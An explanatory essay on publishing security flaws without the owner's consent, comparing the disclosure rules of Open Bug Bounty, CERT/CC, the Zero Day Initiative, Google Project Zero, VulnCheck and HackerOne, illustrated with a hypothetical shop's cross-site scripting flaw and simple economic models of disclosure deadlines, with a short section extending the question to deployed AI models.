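# Publishing security flaws without the owner's consent, from websites to AI models

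## What it means to publish a flaw without the owner's consent

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the people who can repair a security flaw in a computer system, the people it endangers, or both, about the flaw. The person who discovers a flaw often has no tie to the organisation whose system contains it, and the two may disagree about who should be told, in how much detail and when. Many arrangements let the organisation make the final decision. In others, a third party takes the report, warns the organisation and waits for a set time. It then publishes the flaw, or lets the discoverer publish it, even if the organisation has never agreed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, publishes software flaws on such terms. Open Bug Bounty, a non-profit platform that independent security researchers started in 2014,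 does something similar for websites.

The same problem now arises with AI models, where a developer may ignore a report, reject it or have no way to receive one. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. This definition covers both a web page that runs a stranger's code and a chatbot that gives out instructions its developer trained it to withhold.

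### The four parties

The finder discovers the flaw and reports it. I Am The Cavalry, a grassroots group of security researchers, lists five motives for finders: protecting people, solving a puzzle, prestige, profit, and protest or patriotism. It says most researchers have at least two. These motives can conflict over publication, because a finder who wants prestige needs a public page with a name on it, while one who wants money may do better by accepting payment in return for a promise of silence.

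The owner runs or makes the affected system. CERT/CC splits this role into the vendor, who creates the product, and the deployer, who has to install the repair. Owners want time to fix the flaw, and many want it kept quiet. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists protecting trade secrets and fear of bad press as reasons vendors prefer secrecy. Many other owners have no view. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) found that vendors are often unprepared to receive reports from outsiders, either because they are small or new, or because they are experienced in their own engineering field but have only recently connected their products to a network. An owner who doesn't reply may therefore be refusing consent, or may have nobody reading the reports.

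The intermediary receives the finder's report, notifies the owner and may publish. Its goals depend largely on who funds it. The public wants to know whether it is at risk and what to do about it. Attackers read the same public announcements, and CERT/CC warns in its guide that telling people about a problem without giving them a way to remedy it can give attackers the advantage until a fix arrives.

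### Testing, listing and details

Suppose a small shop sells teapots through a website with a search box. When a visitor searches for "blue teapot", the site shows those words at the top of the results page. The site inserts the search text into the page without cleaning it first, so if someone types program code, the code becomes part of the page and the browser runs it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. It endangers other visitors because an attacker can hide code in a link to the shop's search page and send the link to a customer, whose browser then runs the code as though the shop had written it. The code might alter the payment form or copy what the customer types.

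Suppose a finder notices this and the shop has never invited anyone to look. The shop might or might not consent to each of three separate things.

The first is the testing. A finder can install a desktop program on a private machine and test it without disturbing anybody, but the teapot shop's site exists only on the shop's own server. XSS is a mild case. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) note that a finder can discover it without intrusive techniques, by browsing a site and putting small blocks of code into the input fields, and that this spares a platform some awkward questions of liability. Open Bug Bounty relies on this and accepts reports on any website, provided that the finder tested it non-intrusively.

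The second is being listed as vulnerable, when someone announces that the shop has an unrepaired flaw but gives no details. Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products and in Google's own, began a trial of this in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the date its 90-day deadline expires. As of 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed more than forty open reports, among them one on AMD's Radeon with a deadline of 7 January 2027. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and argued that the existence of flaws in software should surprise nobody. He conceded that the listing may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have no other firms downstream waiting for their fix.

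That defence works better for a phone's operating system than for a teapot shop's website. An attacker who learns only that Android contains a flaw somewhere has learned almost nothing. The shop's site has perhaps three input fields, and nearly all the Open Bug Bounty reports in Ruohonen and Allodi's data concerned XSS. From a public entry about the shop, even one without technical details, an attacker could still learn which site to try and what to try on it.

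The third is the publication of the details: the exact address, the input and the effect, enough for a stranger to repeat the attack.

A practice can require the owner's consent for one of these but not another. HackerOne runs reporting programmes for paying owners. Each owner agrees to testing in advance by publishing a policy on what finders may test, and chooses settings that determine whether the details are ever published. Project Zero lists a product within days without asking the owner, but withholds the details until the deadline or until 30 days after a fix. Open Bug Bounty doesn't need the owner's agreement for any of the three, except that an owner who opens a reward programme on the platform can restrict finders to private reports, which have no public entry. The finder may still publish the details of a private report later.

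### Four practices

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details of a flaw, often without warning the owner. Its defenders argue that users deserve to know the risk and that publicity forces the owner to fix the flaw. Ruohonen and Allodi trace the practice to a 1990s movement and to many vendors' reluctance to acknowledge or fix the flaws that finders reported.

In private disclosure the finder tells the owner and nobody else, and the owner decides whether the public will ever hear of it. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a taxonomy on the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, calls this "discretionary" disclosure and observes that when owners ignored such reports, frustrated finders turned to full disclosure. (CERT/CC uses "private disclosure" for something else, a vendor quietly notifying its own customers.)

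Coordinated disclosure with a deadline also begins with a private report, but publication follows a repair or a fixed or agreed period. The time between notice and permitted publication is the grace period. The name causes confusion because Google Project Zero (2019) uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for the older custom that its own deadline replaced, in which the vendor always sets the date.

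Disclosure by permission means that a finder may publish a flaw only if the owner agrees. The finder accepts these terms beforehand, usually on a platform that owners pay for, and they may forbid publication altogether. Bugcrowd, one such platform, forbids disclosure in bug bounty programmes, in which owners reward finders for reports, unless the programme states another policy.

Non-consensual disclosure means notifying the owner of a flaw and then publishing it whether or not the owner agrees. Publishing at a deadline the owner has not agreed to therefore counts. Full disclosure without warning does not require the owner's consent either, but it gives the owner no notice and so no chance to act before publication.

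### The teapot shop on day 0, day 30 and day 90

Suppose the finder acts on day 0. In one version, the shop replies and repairs the search page on day 20. In the other, it never replies and the flaw stays. The deadline follows Project Zero's rule, under which details come out 30 days after a repair, or on day 90 if there is none. Under disclosure by permission, the shop has joined a platform that treats silence as a refusal. For simplicity, the shop that replies takes 20 days under every practice, although publicity might well have made it act sooner.

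| Practice | The shop | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | answers | Everyone has the details; flaw open | Everyone has the details; flaw repaired | No change |
| Full disclosure | is silent | Everyone has the details; flaw open | No change | No change |
| Private disclosure | answers | Finder and shop know | Finder and shop know; flaw repaired | The public knows only if the shop has chosen to tell it |
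| Private disclosure | is silent | Finder knows; the shop has an unanswered message | No change | No change; flaw open |
| Coordinated, with a deadline | answers | Finder, intermediary and shop know | The same three know; flaw repaired | Everyone has had the details since day 50 |
| Coordinated, with a deadline | is silent | Finder and intermediary know; the shop has an unanswered notice | No change | Everyone has the details; flaw open |
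| By permission | answers | Finder, platform and shop know | The same three know; flaw repaired | Everyone knows if the shop agreed; otherwise the same three |
| By permission | is silent | Finder and platform know; the shop has an unanswered notice | No change | No change; flaw open |

If the shop answers, the last three practices look alike on day 30, and the remaining dispute is whether the public should learn about a problem that no longer exists. The silent shop is the hard case. Two practices leave its customers ignorant of an open flaw indefinitely. The other two inform customers and attackers at the same moment, full disclosure on the first day and the deadline on the ninetieth. By then, the deadline has only given the shop 90 days in which it could have acted and did not. The deadline's value must come from other shops that repair a flaw because the date is approaching, and whether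 there are many of them is an empirical question.

The table shows who has been told about a flaw, but others may know about it too. Google Project Zero defends its deadline partly on the ground that attackers regularly find the same flaws as defenders. If so, "finder and platform know" may leave out attackers, and the silent shop's customers may be in danger even if everyone who was told keeps the flaw secret.

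Disclosure practices also treat an owner's silence differently from a refusal. HackerOne's *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a default setting under which a resolved report becomes public 30 days after a request to publish it, unless the owner objects. Under the stricter "mutual agreement" setting, the report also stays private if the owner does nothing. As a last resort, HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow the finder to publish after 180 days of unanswered requests, unless the programme's own policy forbids it. But a finder may request publication only of a closed report, so on a literal reading the waiting period never begins if the owner never closes the report.

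Under a deadline, a vendor's refusal can lead to earlier publication. CERT/CC may publish early if a vendor doesn't respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists. Project Zero makes its file on a flaw public when the vendor says it won't issue a fix, reasoning that a vendor that doesn't consider something a security problem has no grounds for asking others to keep it secret.

### Who is disinterested

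Readers of a published flaw, and owners named in one, have reason to ask whether the intermediary had a stake in the outcome. Its motives are hard to check, but it is easier to check who pays it, who decides on publication, and who can stop publication.

Open Bug Bounty says that its volunteers pay the hosting costs themselves. Ruohonen and Allodi call it a one-sided platform, meaning that it takes reports without the owners having joined it. According to the platform, the finder decides whether to publish and can delete a report only before its details are published. The platform also says that it never removes entries for political or business reasons, but that it does delete reports whose finders demand money for deleting them.

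CERT/CC is publicly funded. Householder and colleagues record that the US Department of Defense funded their work through its contract with the institute that houses CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch exists. Vendors can negotiate the date, but CERT/CC makes the final decision about its own advisories, which it calls vulnerability notes, and may decline a case. Neither the vendor nor the finder can veto a note, though the finder remains free to publish elsewhere. A small point against CERT/CC is that the policy names sponsors among the trusted parties who may receive information before the public does.

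HackerOne's paying customers are the owners of the systems that finders report on. The owner chooses the setting and can refuse publication under any of them. The arrangement is not improper, since owners are buying a testing service, but it makes HackerOne a poor judge of whether a flaw should become public against a customer's wishes.

The first question is not enough on its own. Project Zero finds flaws itself rather than acting as an intermediary, and Google, which pays for it, competes with several of the companies on its list. Five of the six reports that its page showed as past their deadline and still unfixed in early November 2026 concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, which suggests that the team is not lenient toward Google. A fixed rule that the team applies in public can partly make up for the lack of an independent budget, though Google could still change the rule.

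### A deployed AI model

An AI model that people use through its developer's service is, like the teapot shop's website, a single live service under the developer's control. Outsiders can test it only by using it on the developer's terms, and the developer can change it for everyone at once, as Householder and colleagues also observe of hosted software. It is less certain with a model than with a search box, though, that the change really closes the flaw. Like packaged software, the model may also be built into many other firms' products, which then share its flaws. Some flaws are also transferable, meaning they work with little change on several developers' models. One example is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. CERT/CC's guide notes that flaws in shared components call for coordination among many parties. A model flaw complicates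 consent because there may be a dozen owners, only some of whom reply, and a publication date that is fair to the first one notified may expose another who was never notified.

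## The rules by which intermediaries check, notify and publish

Before an intermediary publishes a flaw that the owner would rather hide, it has to confirm that the flaw is real, find someone to warn and start the countdown to publication. The best-known intermediaries have all put their procedures in writing, but outsiders can check only some of what they promise. The procedures differ most on what to do when an owner never replies. One intermediary may publish after three weeks, while another won't publish the owner's name at all.

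### Open Bug Bounty, from report to publication

Open Bug Bounty began as XSSposed ("XSS exposed"), a public archive of cross-site scripting flaws. Smolaks reported in *Non-Profit XSS Vulnerability Archive Launched* that within days of its launch in June 2014, the archive held working flaws on 72 websites, including IBM's and Gizmodo's. In its first year, finders could choose between coordinated and full disclosure, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *open bug bounty program takes web security one step further*. The archive launched the Open Bug Bounty programme in 2015. By 2018, when Ruohonen and Allodi described the platform, finders had to wait out a grace period before publishing any details.

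Besides XSS, Open Bug Bounty accepts reports of cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker make a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend, and a few other common web flaws. It rejects reports of SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a site's database, unless the owner runs a reward programme, in which case the finder must write to the owner directly. It also bars scanners that might slow a site down and allows one report per domain per day. It does allow some automation, and Ruohonen and Allodi conclude from the large number of reports that finders can't have discovered them all by hand.

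To report the teapot shop's search page, a finder fills in a web form with the page's address and a harmless piece of test code, which typically makes an alert box pop up. The platform then loads the address and sees whether the box appears. Ruohonen and Allodi note that a machine can easily do this, and could repeat it later to learn whether the owner has repaired the page. But the volunteers say they spend their nights verifying submissions, and Open Bug Bounty's *FAQ for Researchers* gives the usual wait as up to five days for XSS and up to ten for subtler flaws. They also refuse to work through long reports. By their count, 99.9% of the reports they reject either concern a type of flaw they don't accept or describe something they can't easily reproduce. The platform has no income, but it can check reports on any website in the world because it accepts so few kinds of flaw.

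After confirming the flaw, the platform sends out a notice and creates a public page that names the site and the type of flaw. Open Bug Bounty states in its standard text, which the vulnerability database Vulners reproduces, that it has verified the flaw and notified the website's operator, and that it is hiding the technical details for now. The shop's name therefore appears on a public list of vulnerable sites within days, and only the technical details stay hidden during the grace period.

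The notice goes to standard security addresses, any security contact on the website, addresses that the finder supplies and the site's social media accounts. It doesn't contain the details of the flaw, so the owner has to write to the finder to get them. Recipients can also unsubscribe from all further notices. Many of these messages may not reach the right person, so a site could be listed without its owner knowing. Ruohonen and Allodi cite earlier research in which many of the people responsible for vulnerable websites were unreachable, and they suspect that some of the platform's notification dates record only an attempt to make contact.

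The platform says that once it has notified the owner, it never acts as an intermediary between owner and finder, though it offers to help owners who can't reach a finder. On the same page it calls itself a global "Coordinator" and a "trusted liaison" in the sense of ISO 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure. These descriptions are compatible only if coordinating means little more than introducing the parties. The platform's rules don't commit it to following up with an owner who doesn't answer.

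The finder may publish the details 90 days after submitting the report, or after 30 days if the owner has repaired the flaw. The wording is unclear about whether the 30 days run from the report or the repair. If the finder loses interest, the details are never published. Ruohonen and Allodi suppose this is rare, because much of a finder's reward is public credit.

Open Bug Bounty also discourages some of the reports for which publication without consent would matter most. On its submission page, *Coordinated and Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, it asks finders to avoid flaws that the owner is unlikely to fix, and in its FAQ it advises against reporting "small, dysfunctional or abandoned websites". The advice is sensible, since publishing a flaw that nobody will fix mostly helps attackers. But if finders follow it, the platform's records will make website owners in general look more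 responsive than they are.

There is little independent evidence that the platform follows its rules. In *Open Bug Bounty?*, a message to a mailing list for university security staff, Cheetham (2016) wrote that his university in New Zealand had received one report, and that the platform had behaved as it described itself. The periods of 30 and 90 days were the same in April 2024 as in 2018, but finders now log in with codes emailed by Open Bug Bounty instead of a Twitter account. The site was still online in spring 2026. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, recorded visits in March, and URLert, which checks web addresses for threats, listed the domain as active in April. These records do not show whether volunteers still process new reports.

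### CERT/CC, from report to vulnerability note

CERT/CC has worked to a deadline for much longer. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that from 9 October 2000 the 45-day rule would apply to all vulnerabilities CERT/CC received. CERT/CC still uses his text almost word for word, but has dropped the word "all".

CERT/CC's analysts read a report, try to verify it and decide whether to help. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor, because staff are short of time, or because they think CERT/CC could add little. CERT/CC then tells the finder and recommends a good-faith attempt to work with the vendor directly before any publication. Open Bug Bounty, by contrast, sorts reports by whether a test succeeds.

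If CERT/CC accepts the case, it forwards the report to the vendor, with the finder's name and contact details unless the finder objects. Under its policy, the 45 days start with the report, but under its coordination guide they start with the first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference should be small if CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as it practically can, as it says it does.

CERT/CC thinks a deadline shorter than 45 days wouldn't realistically speed up repairs, because 45 days is already tough for a large organisation. It thinks waiting for a patch however long it takes would be worse than keeping the 45-day deadline, because finders who see no responsible body publishing feel they have to publish on their own to make the vendor act. It will publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing an industry standard or the core of an operating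 system.

If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and helps to warn "downstream" vendors, the firms that build the product into their own products. If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert the downstream firms itself, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes a vulnerability note. One or two weeks before publication, it normally shows the draft to the vendor and the finder for comment. It may still decide at this stage not to publish.

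A vendor that disputes a flaw can't stop CERT/CC from publishing a note about it, but can respond in the note. CERT/CC asks vendors for statements, checks that they are authentic and posts them even when they contradict its own assessment. Open Bug Bounty's rules give website owners no comparable right of reply. Owners can write a recommendation on the finder's profile, but that is of little use if they think the report is wrong.

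A hostile vendor can also try to keep a flaw obscure by denying it a CVE identifier, the number that lets security tools and advisories refer to the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these numbers, and many vendors are authorities for their own products. CERT/CC prefers to let such a vendor assign the number, but does so itself if none of the affected vendors is an authority, if an authority declines or can't, or if several vendors are involved and it isn't quickly clear which should assign it. CERT/CC reports its numbers to the central CVE list even when it never publishes a note, and the US National Vulnerability Database then publishes an entry too. If CERT/CC has taken the case and considers the flaw eligible, a vendor's refusal therefore can't keep it out of the public catalogue.

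### Publishing sooner when the vendor is silent or refuses

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which the security company TippingPoint founded in 2005 and Trend Micro now runs under its TrendAI brand, buys reports from finders. Its staff reproduce each flaw before paying for it, and a finder who sells one must leave all further disclosure to ZDI. ZDI used to wait for the vendor's patch before publishing, however long that took. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010) reports that ZDI complained that some vendors had grown too comfortable with this and set a limit of six months. ZDI later cut the limit to 120 days, and says in its *new disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* that this helped shorten repair times.

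Under the Zero Day Initiative's (ZDI) *Disclosure Policy*, a vendor gets the 120 days only if it answers. ZDI writes to the vendor's listed contacts, or to standard addresses such as security@ and support@, and tries again if it gets no acknowledgement within five business days. After five more, it may turn to a third party, which according to ZDI's *FAQs* might be an industry partner or a national computer emergency team. It may publish fifteen business days (about three weeks) after the first message, so a vendor that doesn't reply can lose more than three months of secrecy. The reasoning is probably that a vendor who isn't reading the messages isn't preparing a patch either, so further delay protects nobody. The rule is hardest on small firms, which may have nobody watching the inbox.

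If the vendor provides neither a patch nor a reasonable explanation within the 120 days, ZDI publishes a limited advisory that includes protective measures. It promises never to let a flaw be "kept quiet" because a vendor doesn't want to fix it, and plans to publish a summary of its exchanges with such vendors. For flaws that result from a faulty patch, it allows only 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how dangerous the flaw is.

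Google's Project Zero finds flaws itself and gives vendors 90 days to fix them, whether or not they reply. Its *90+30 policy* gives users a full 30 days to install a patch released within that time, so if the patch comes out on day 83, the details come out on day 113. A vendor that has missed day 90 can ask for a 14-day extension if it will deliver a patch in that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days and the extension three.

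In January 2015 Google Project Zero published details of flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to patch them. A senior Microsoft security manager publicly criticised Google for this, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The next month Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension as a concession to this complaint, citing a case of the same kind. It has rarely granted any other extension: by its own count, 10 in 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, whose details it published after 216 days.

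Project Zero's trial of announcing a report within a week is aimed at the same downstream firms that CERT/CC tries to warn. Willis explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers who use the chip pass it on to their customers, and he hopes a public announcement will make those firms ask for it. CERT/CC tells downstream firms privately, but Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. It can therefore alert these firms only by alerting everyone. ZDI keeps a similar public list of upcoming advisories, with the vendor's name and the date of notice.

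VulnCheck, a company that supplies its customers with information on vulnerabilities, gives a vendor 120 days with no extensions, then publishes even if the vendor has issued nothing. The deadline drops to seven days if attackers are using the flaw. VulnCheck also stays out of any reporting programme that forbids publication. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as revised on 6 March 2026, adds that the timeline "may no longer apply" if a vendor states that it won't fix the flaw or issue an advisory. This resembles Project Zero's practice of making its report public when a vendor declines to fix a flaw. Under both policies, a vendor that writes back to refuse may see the details published sooner than one that doesn't reply, the reverse of ZDI's arrangement.

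Publication without consent is easier to defend if everyone outside the vendor is treated alike during the waiting period, but often they aren't. VulnCheck may give its customers the details while the vendor is still working on a repair. ZDI sends its customers protective filters when it notifies the vendor, though it encrypts them and describes them only vaguely so that nobody can work out the flaw. CERT/CC informs a circle of trusted parties. Anyone who is neither a customer nor in that circle has no protection until the deadline.

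### Publication only with the owner's agreement

Under *Publishing External Vulnerabilities*, HackerOne lets finders post flaws they found outside its customers' programmes only if they have already told the organisation, and the organisation has confirmed a repair and agreed to publication. HackerOne says full disclosure "has its time and place" but does not allow it for these flaws.

If an organisation doesn't reply to the finder, HackerOne lets the finder publish without naming it, and removes every mention of the organisation and its systems. The rule is odd because HackerOne also requires confirmation of the repair, which an organisation that has never answered can't have given. On a generous reading, the rule waives the organisation's consent and perhaps the confirmation too. Other finders can learn from the technique, and the first finder gets some credit, but the rule doesn't help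 the teapot shop's customers, because the report wouldn't name the shop.

Owners have even more control inside paid programmes. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026) compares the terms of five platforms that run them and finds that only HackerOne gives finders any right to publish after a set time without the owner's agreement. Intigriti requires written approval from both the company and Intigriti itself. YesWeHack has no procedure for requesting publication. Zerocopter's duty of confidentiality expires five years after the agreement ends. binreaper is an independent finder who takes part in all five platforms and openly argues for reform, but the comparison is based on quoted contract terms that anyone can check.

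| Intermediary | Who verifies the flaw | Who contacts the owner | Grace period | Who decides on publication | Does silence block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Bug Bounty | The platform, partly by machine | The platform once; after that the owner and finder are on their own | 90 days, or 30 if repaired | The finder | No, but the finder must act |
| CERT/CC | Its analysts | CERT/CC | 45 days, adjustable | CERT/CC for its own notes; the finder may publish elsewhere | No |
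| Zero Day Initiative | Its staff, before buying the report | Zero Day Initiative | 120 days; about three weeks if the vendor never answers | Zero Day Initiative | No; it can bring publication forward |
| Google Project Zero | The team, as finder | The team | 90 days, or 30 after a timely repair; seven days if attackers are using the flaw | The team, by a fixed rule | No |
| VulnCheck | Presumably VulnCheck; its policy has no rule on this | VulnCheck | 120 days; seven if attackers are using the flaw | VulnCheck | No |
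| HackerOne, for outside flaws | The owner, by confirming the repair | The finder | None | The owner | Yes, unless the finder leaves out the owner's name |

### Weak and strong brokerage

Ruohonen and Allodi sort bug bounty platforms by how much of the disclosure they handle. In weak brokerage, the platform leaves the finder and owner to coordinate with each other. Their examples are Open Bug Bounty and HackerOne, which mainly gives finders its customers' contact details. In strong brokerage, the intermediary handles all communication with the owner on the finder's behalf and may also decide whether to publish. Their example is ZDI, which they class as two-sided because it has paying customers, but those customers buy protection for their own networks and needn't be the vendors whose flaws ZDI publishes.

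Their only example of a strong broker without paying customers is a platform called Vulnerability Lab, which they list with a question mark. CERT/CC, which they treat as a separate kind of channel, seems to fit better. It takes reports on any vendor, handles the communication and controls its own notes. It is lenient for a strong broker, though, because it lets finders publish on their own at any time, whereas ZDI bars finders who break its exclusive hold on a report.

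The distinction matters most when the owner doesn't reply. Under weak brokerage the outcome depends on the finder's persistence, because nobody else will write a second time, look for a better address or keep track of the date. Ruohonen and Allodi think the platform's name still carries some authority, so an owner may take a message more seriously when a known platform is involved. Under strong brokerage the outcome depends on whether the intermediary accepts the case. An XSS flaw in the teapot shop's search box would easily pass Open Bug Bounty's test, but CERT/CC would probably decline it as minor. CERT/CC would be more likely to accept a serious flaw that takes ten pages to explain, while Open Bug Bounty's volunteers wouldn't read the report.

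Weak brokerage also takes much less work. Open Bug Bounty could handle nearly 160,000 reports in under three years because it did no further work on a report after sending the notice.

### Uninvited reports and requests for a reward

An uninvited notice can look like the start of a demand for money. In the 2016 exchange to which Cheetham contributed, a system administrator at the University of Texas at Austin who had received a notice from Open Bug Bounty compared it to spam that tells people someone has shared an opinion about them and invites them to sign up to read it. An engineer at another university compared uninvited testing to a salesman's cold call and said it was likely to end in a lawsuit or criminal case. Cheetham replied that no money was involved.

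He was right about the platform, which charges owners nothing and pays finders nothing, but the procedure puts finders in a strong position. On the day of the notice, a public page already names the site. Only the finder can tell the owner what is wrong, delete the page before the details are published, or decide whether to publish them when the grace period ends. An owner may therefore hear even a polite question about a reward as a threat.

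Under Open Bug Bounty's rules, owners who haven't offered rewards have "absolutely no obligation" to pay. The platform suggests a thank-you, a recommendation on the finder's profile or a token gift such as a T-shirt. Finders may not mention payment until the owner has repaired the flaw, after which they may politely ask for a sign of appreciation. They may never demand anything in exchange for the details, and the platform can permanently suspend the accounts of those who do.

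These are good rules, and the ban on discussing money before the repair addresses the main complaint, but they are harder to enforce. The platform has withdrawn by the time the finder and the owner discuss money, so it learns of a demand only if the owner complains. An owner who has just received a first message from an unknown organisation may not know that the rules exist. The platform is also slightly inconsistent, since its FAQ presents being friendly and not mentioning money too early as ways for finders "to maximize your chances to get an award".

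Some finders who seem to be pressuring an owner are trying to collect a reward they are owed. When the platform introduced private reports, Vigilance Security Magazine's *Major updates and new features challenge crowd-sourcing start-ups for vulnerability reporting* presented them as proof that a flaw had existed, so that companies with official reward programmes could no longer refuse to pay by claiming that it hadn't. The teapot shop never offered a reward, so a finder who asks it for money can only appeal to its goodwill. Ruohonen and Allodi also cite industry surveys in which finders commonly didn't expect payment, so the complaint may concern a minority.

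The behaviour that owners fear does occur outside the platform. In July 2025 a finder wrote to KDE, a free software project, about a serious flaw in a program that one of its websites used. The finder asked whether KDE had a bug bounty programme and offered to supply all the details "if so". In *High-impact vulnerability on one of your subdomains*, Astals Cid (2025) replied that KDE had none and began his response to the conditional offer with "It is a bit sad". The finder's message contained no explicit demand, but it would still have broken Open Bug Bounty's rules by mentioning a reward before the flaw was fixed.

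ZDI avoids the problem by paying finders itself. It sends the vendor full technical details from the start, and the vendor never receives a request for money. CERT/CC also forwards the report itself. Open Bug Bounty could remove much of the pressure by including the details in its first notice. It may leave them out because it sends that notice to several partly guessed addresses, and a working attack could reach the wrong person. As a result, the shop has to contact a stranger to find out what is wrong with its own website, after the platform has already told the public that there is a flaw.

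## Models and statistics on whether a publication deadline speeds repair

A deadline is worth the risk of publishing unrepaired flaws only if it makes enough other owners repair theirs sooner. The Zero Day Initiative credits its shorter limit with faster repairs, but it is judging its own policy and offers no comparison with vendors who had no deadline. Economists have modeled when a deadline should help, and one group of researchers has estimated how much disclosure speeds up patches. That work dates from 2010 or earlier, and some of its assumptions about attackers look doubtful in 2026.

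### Why an owner repairs late

An owner pays the whole cost of a repair and gets only part of the benefit. If an attacker uses the teapot shop's search page to copy card numbers, most of the loss falls on the customers and their banks. The shop may refund a few orders and lose some trade. It weighs the programmer's bill against its own small share of the harm, so it waits longer to fix the page than its customers would want.

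Publication makes delaying a repair more expensive for the shop, because more attackers learn of the flaw and the shop bears a share of the larger losses. Customers also find out who left them exposed. An owner who knows the publication date in advance has a reason to finish the repair before then. If every owner did so, no intermediary would have to publish an unrepaired flaw.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, turned this argument into a model. A "social planner", an imagined authority that wants to keep the total cost to society low, sets a protected period during which the flaw stays secret. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. They give CERT/CC as an example of a real body that could act as the planner. They show that the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, and that the planner should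 shorten the protected period so that the patch comes sooner. In some cases the vendor releases the patch on the day the period ends.

They also considered the complaint that deadlines produce hasty, faulty patches. In their model, a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch. In another version, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the faulty feature. Publication then helps those users as well as attackers, which gives the planner more leverage and makes the best protected period shorter. But the total cost can rise, because the users who can protect themselves impose costs on those who can't.

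### An illustration with invented numbers

The example below is much simpler than the model of Arora and colleagues, and its figures are invented.

Suppose repairing a flaw within t days costs the owner 90,000/t. A repair then costs 3,000 in 30 days, 1,000 in 90 days and 300 in 300 days. Slower repairs cost less because the owner can fit the work around other jobs. Users lose 10 a day while the flaw is secret, since a few attackers already know about it, and 100 a day after someone publishes the details. The owner bears a share s of those losses and repairs the flaw on the day that minimizes its total cost.

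Without a deadline, the owner's cost is 90,000/t + 10st, which is lowest at t = √(9,000/s). With a 90-day deadline, an owner who repairs after day 90 pays 90,000/t + s(900 + 100(t − 90)), which is lowest at t = √(900/s). If √(900/s) is less than 90, the owner repairs on day 90, because repairing earlier would cost more than it saved.

| Owner's share of losses | No deadline | 90-day deadline | 45-day deadline |
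|---|---|---|---|
| Half (s = 0.5) | Repair on day 134; users lose 1,340 | Day 90; 900 | Day 45; 450 |
| A tenth (s = 0.1) | Day 300; 3,000 | Day 95; 1,390 | Day 95; 5,440 |
| A thousandth (s = 0.001) | Day 3,000; 30,000 | Day 949; 86,800 | Day 949; 90,800 |

For the owner who bears a tenth of the losses, the 90-day deadline brings the repair 205 days sooner and cuts users' losses by more than half. The owner's repair bill rises from 300 to about 950, but users save about 1,610, so the deadline produces a net saving even if the owner's extra expense counts as a cost to society.

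The deadline also makes the owner who bears a thousandth of the losses repair the flaw more than five years sooner. That owner's users are still far worse off, because attackers have the details for 859 days before the repair. In a study that measured only the speed of repair, the deadline would appear to be a success.

With these figures, a 90-day deadline reduces users' losses only if the owner bears more than about 6.4% of them. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but any version of the example in which publication helps attackers will have one. The teapot shop could easily fall below it, because if its stolen-card losses fall on banks that never trace them to the shop, it bears almost none of the losses. The calculation also assumes that the owner has read the notice. An owner who hasn't read it can't respond to the threat of publication, and will act only if publication itself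 gets their attention.

In the 45-day column, the deadline helps when the owner bears half the losses, because that owner is able and willing to finish by then. The owner who bears a tenth still repairs on day 95, because repairing faster isn't worth the expense, so the earlier date only gives attackers 45 more days with the details. Its users would have been better off with no deadline. The best deadline for this owner is day 95, when it would finish anyway, which would keep its users' losses to about 950.

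No intermediary knows an owner's costs this precisely, and an owner that could get a later deadline by claiming high costs would always claim them. These are good reasons for a fixed rule with a narrow exception. Google Project Zero's 14-day extension suits an owner like the one in the middle row. If details come out on day 104 instead of day 90, that owner repairs on day 104 and its users lose 1,040 instead of 1,390.

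### When disclosure hurts

Even disclosure that comes with a patch can leave users worse off. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, modelled a firm that finds a flaw in a program it has sold. The firm can announce the flaw and issue an update, but the update protects only customers who install it, and the announcement helps attackers work out what was wrong. Customers differ in how much they value the program and how much an attack would harm them, and they decide whether to buy it and whether to install updates.

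In the model, the firm would choose to disclose under certain conditions, and a law forcing it to disclose would not necessarily improve welfare. Disclosure may harm customers who don't update more than it helps everyone else if there are many of them, or if attacks would have been rare without the announcement.

Choi and colleagues wrote about an owner that discloses its own flaws, but their reasoning applies with more force when an intermediary publishes at a deadline and there is no update, because every customer is then as exposed as those who didn't install one. For a website, the danger comes mostly from publishing before the repair, which exposes all of its customers. The shop's customers install nothing, so repairing its search page protects them all at once, and publishing the details afterwards does them little harm. With packaged software, publication is risky both before and after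 the patch, since many customers keep running the old version long after the patch is released.

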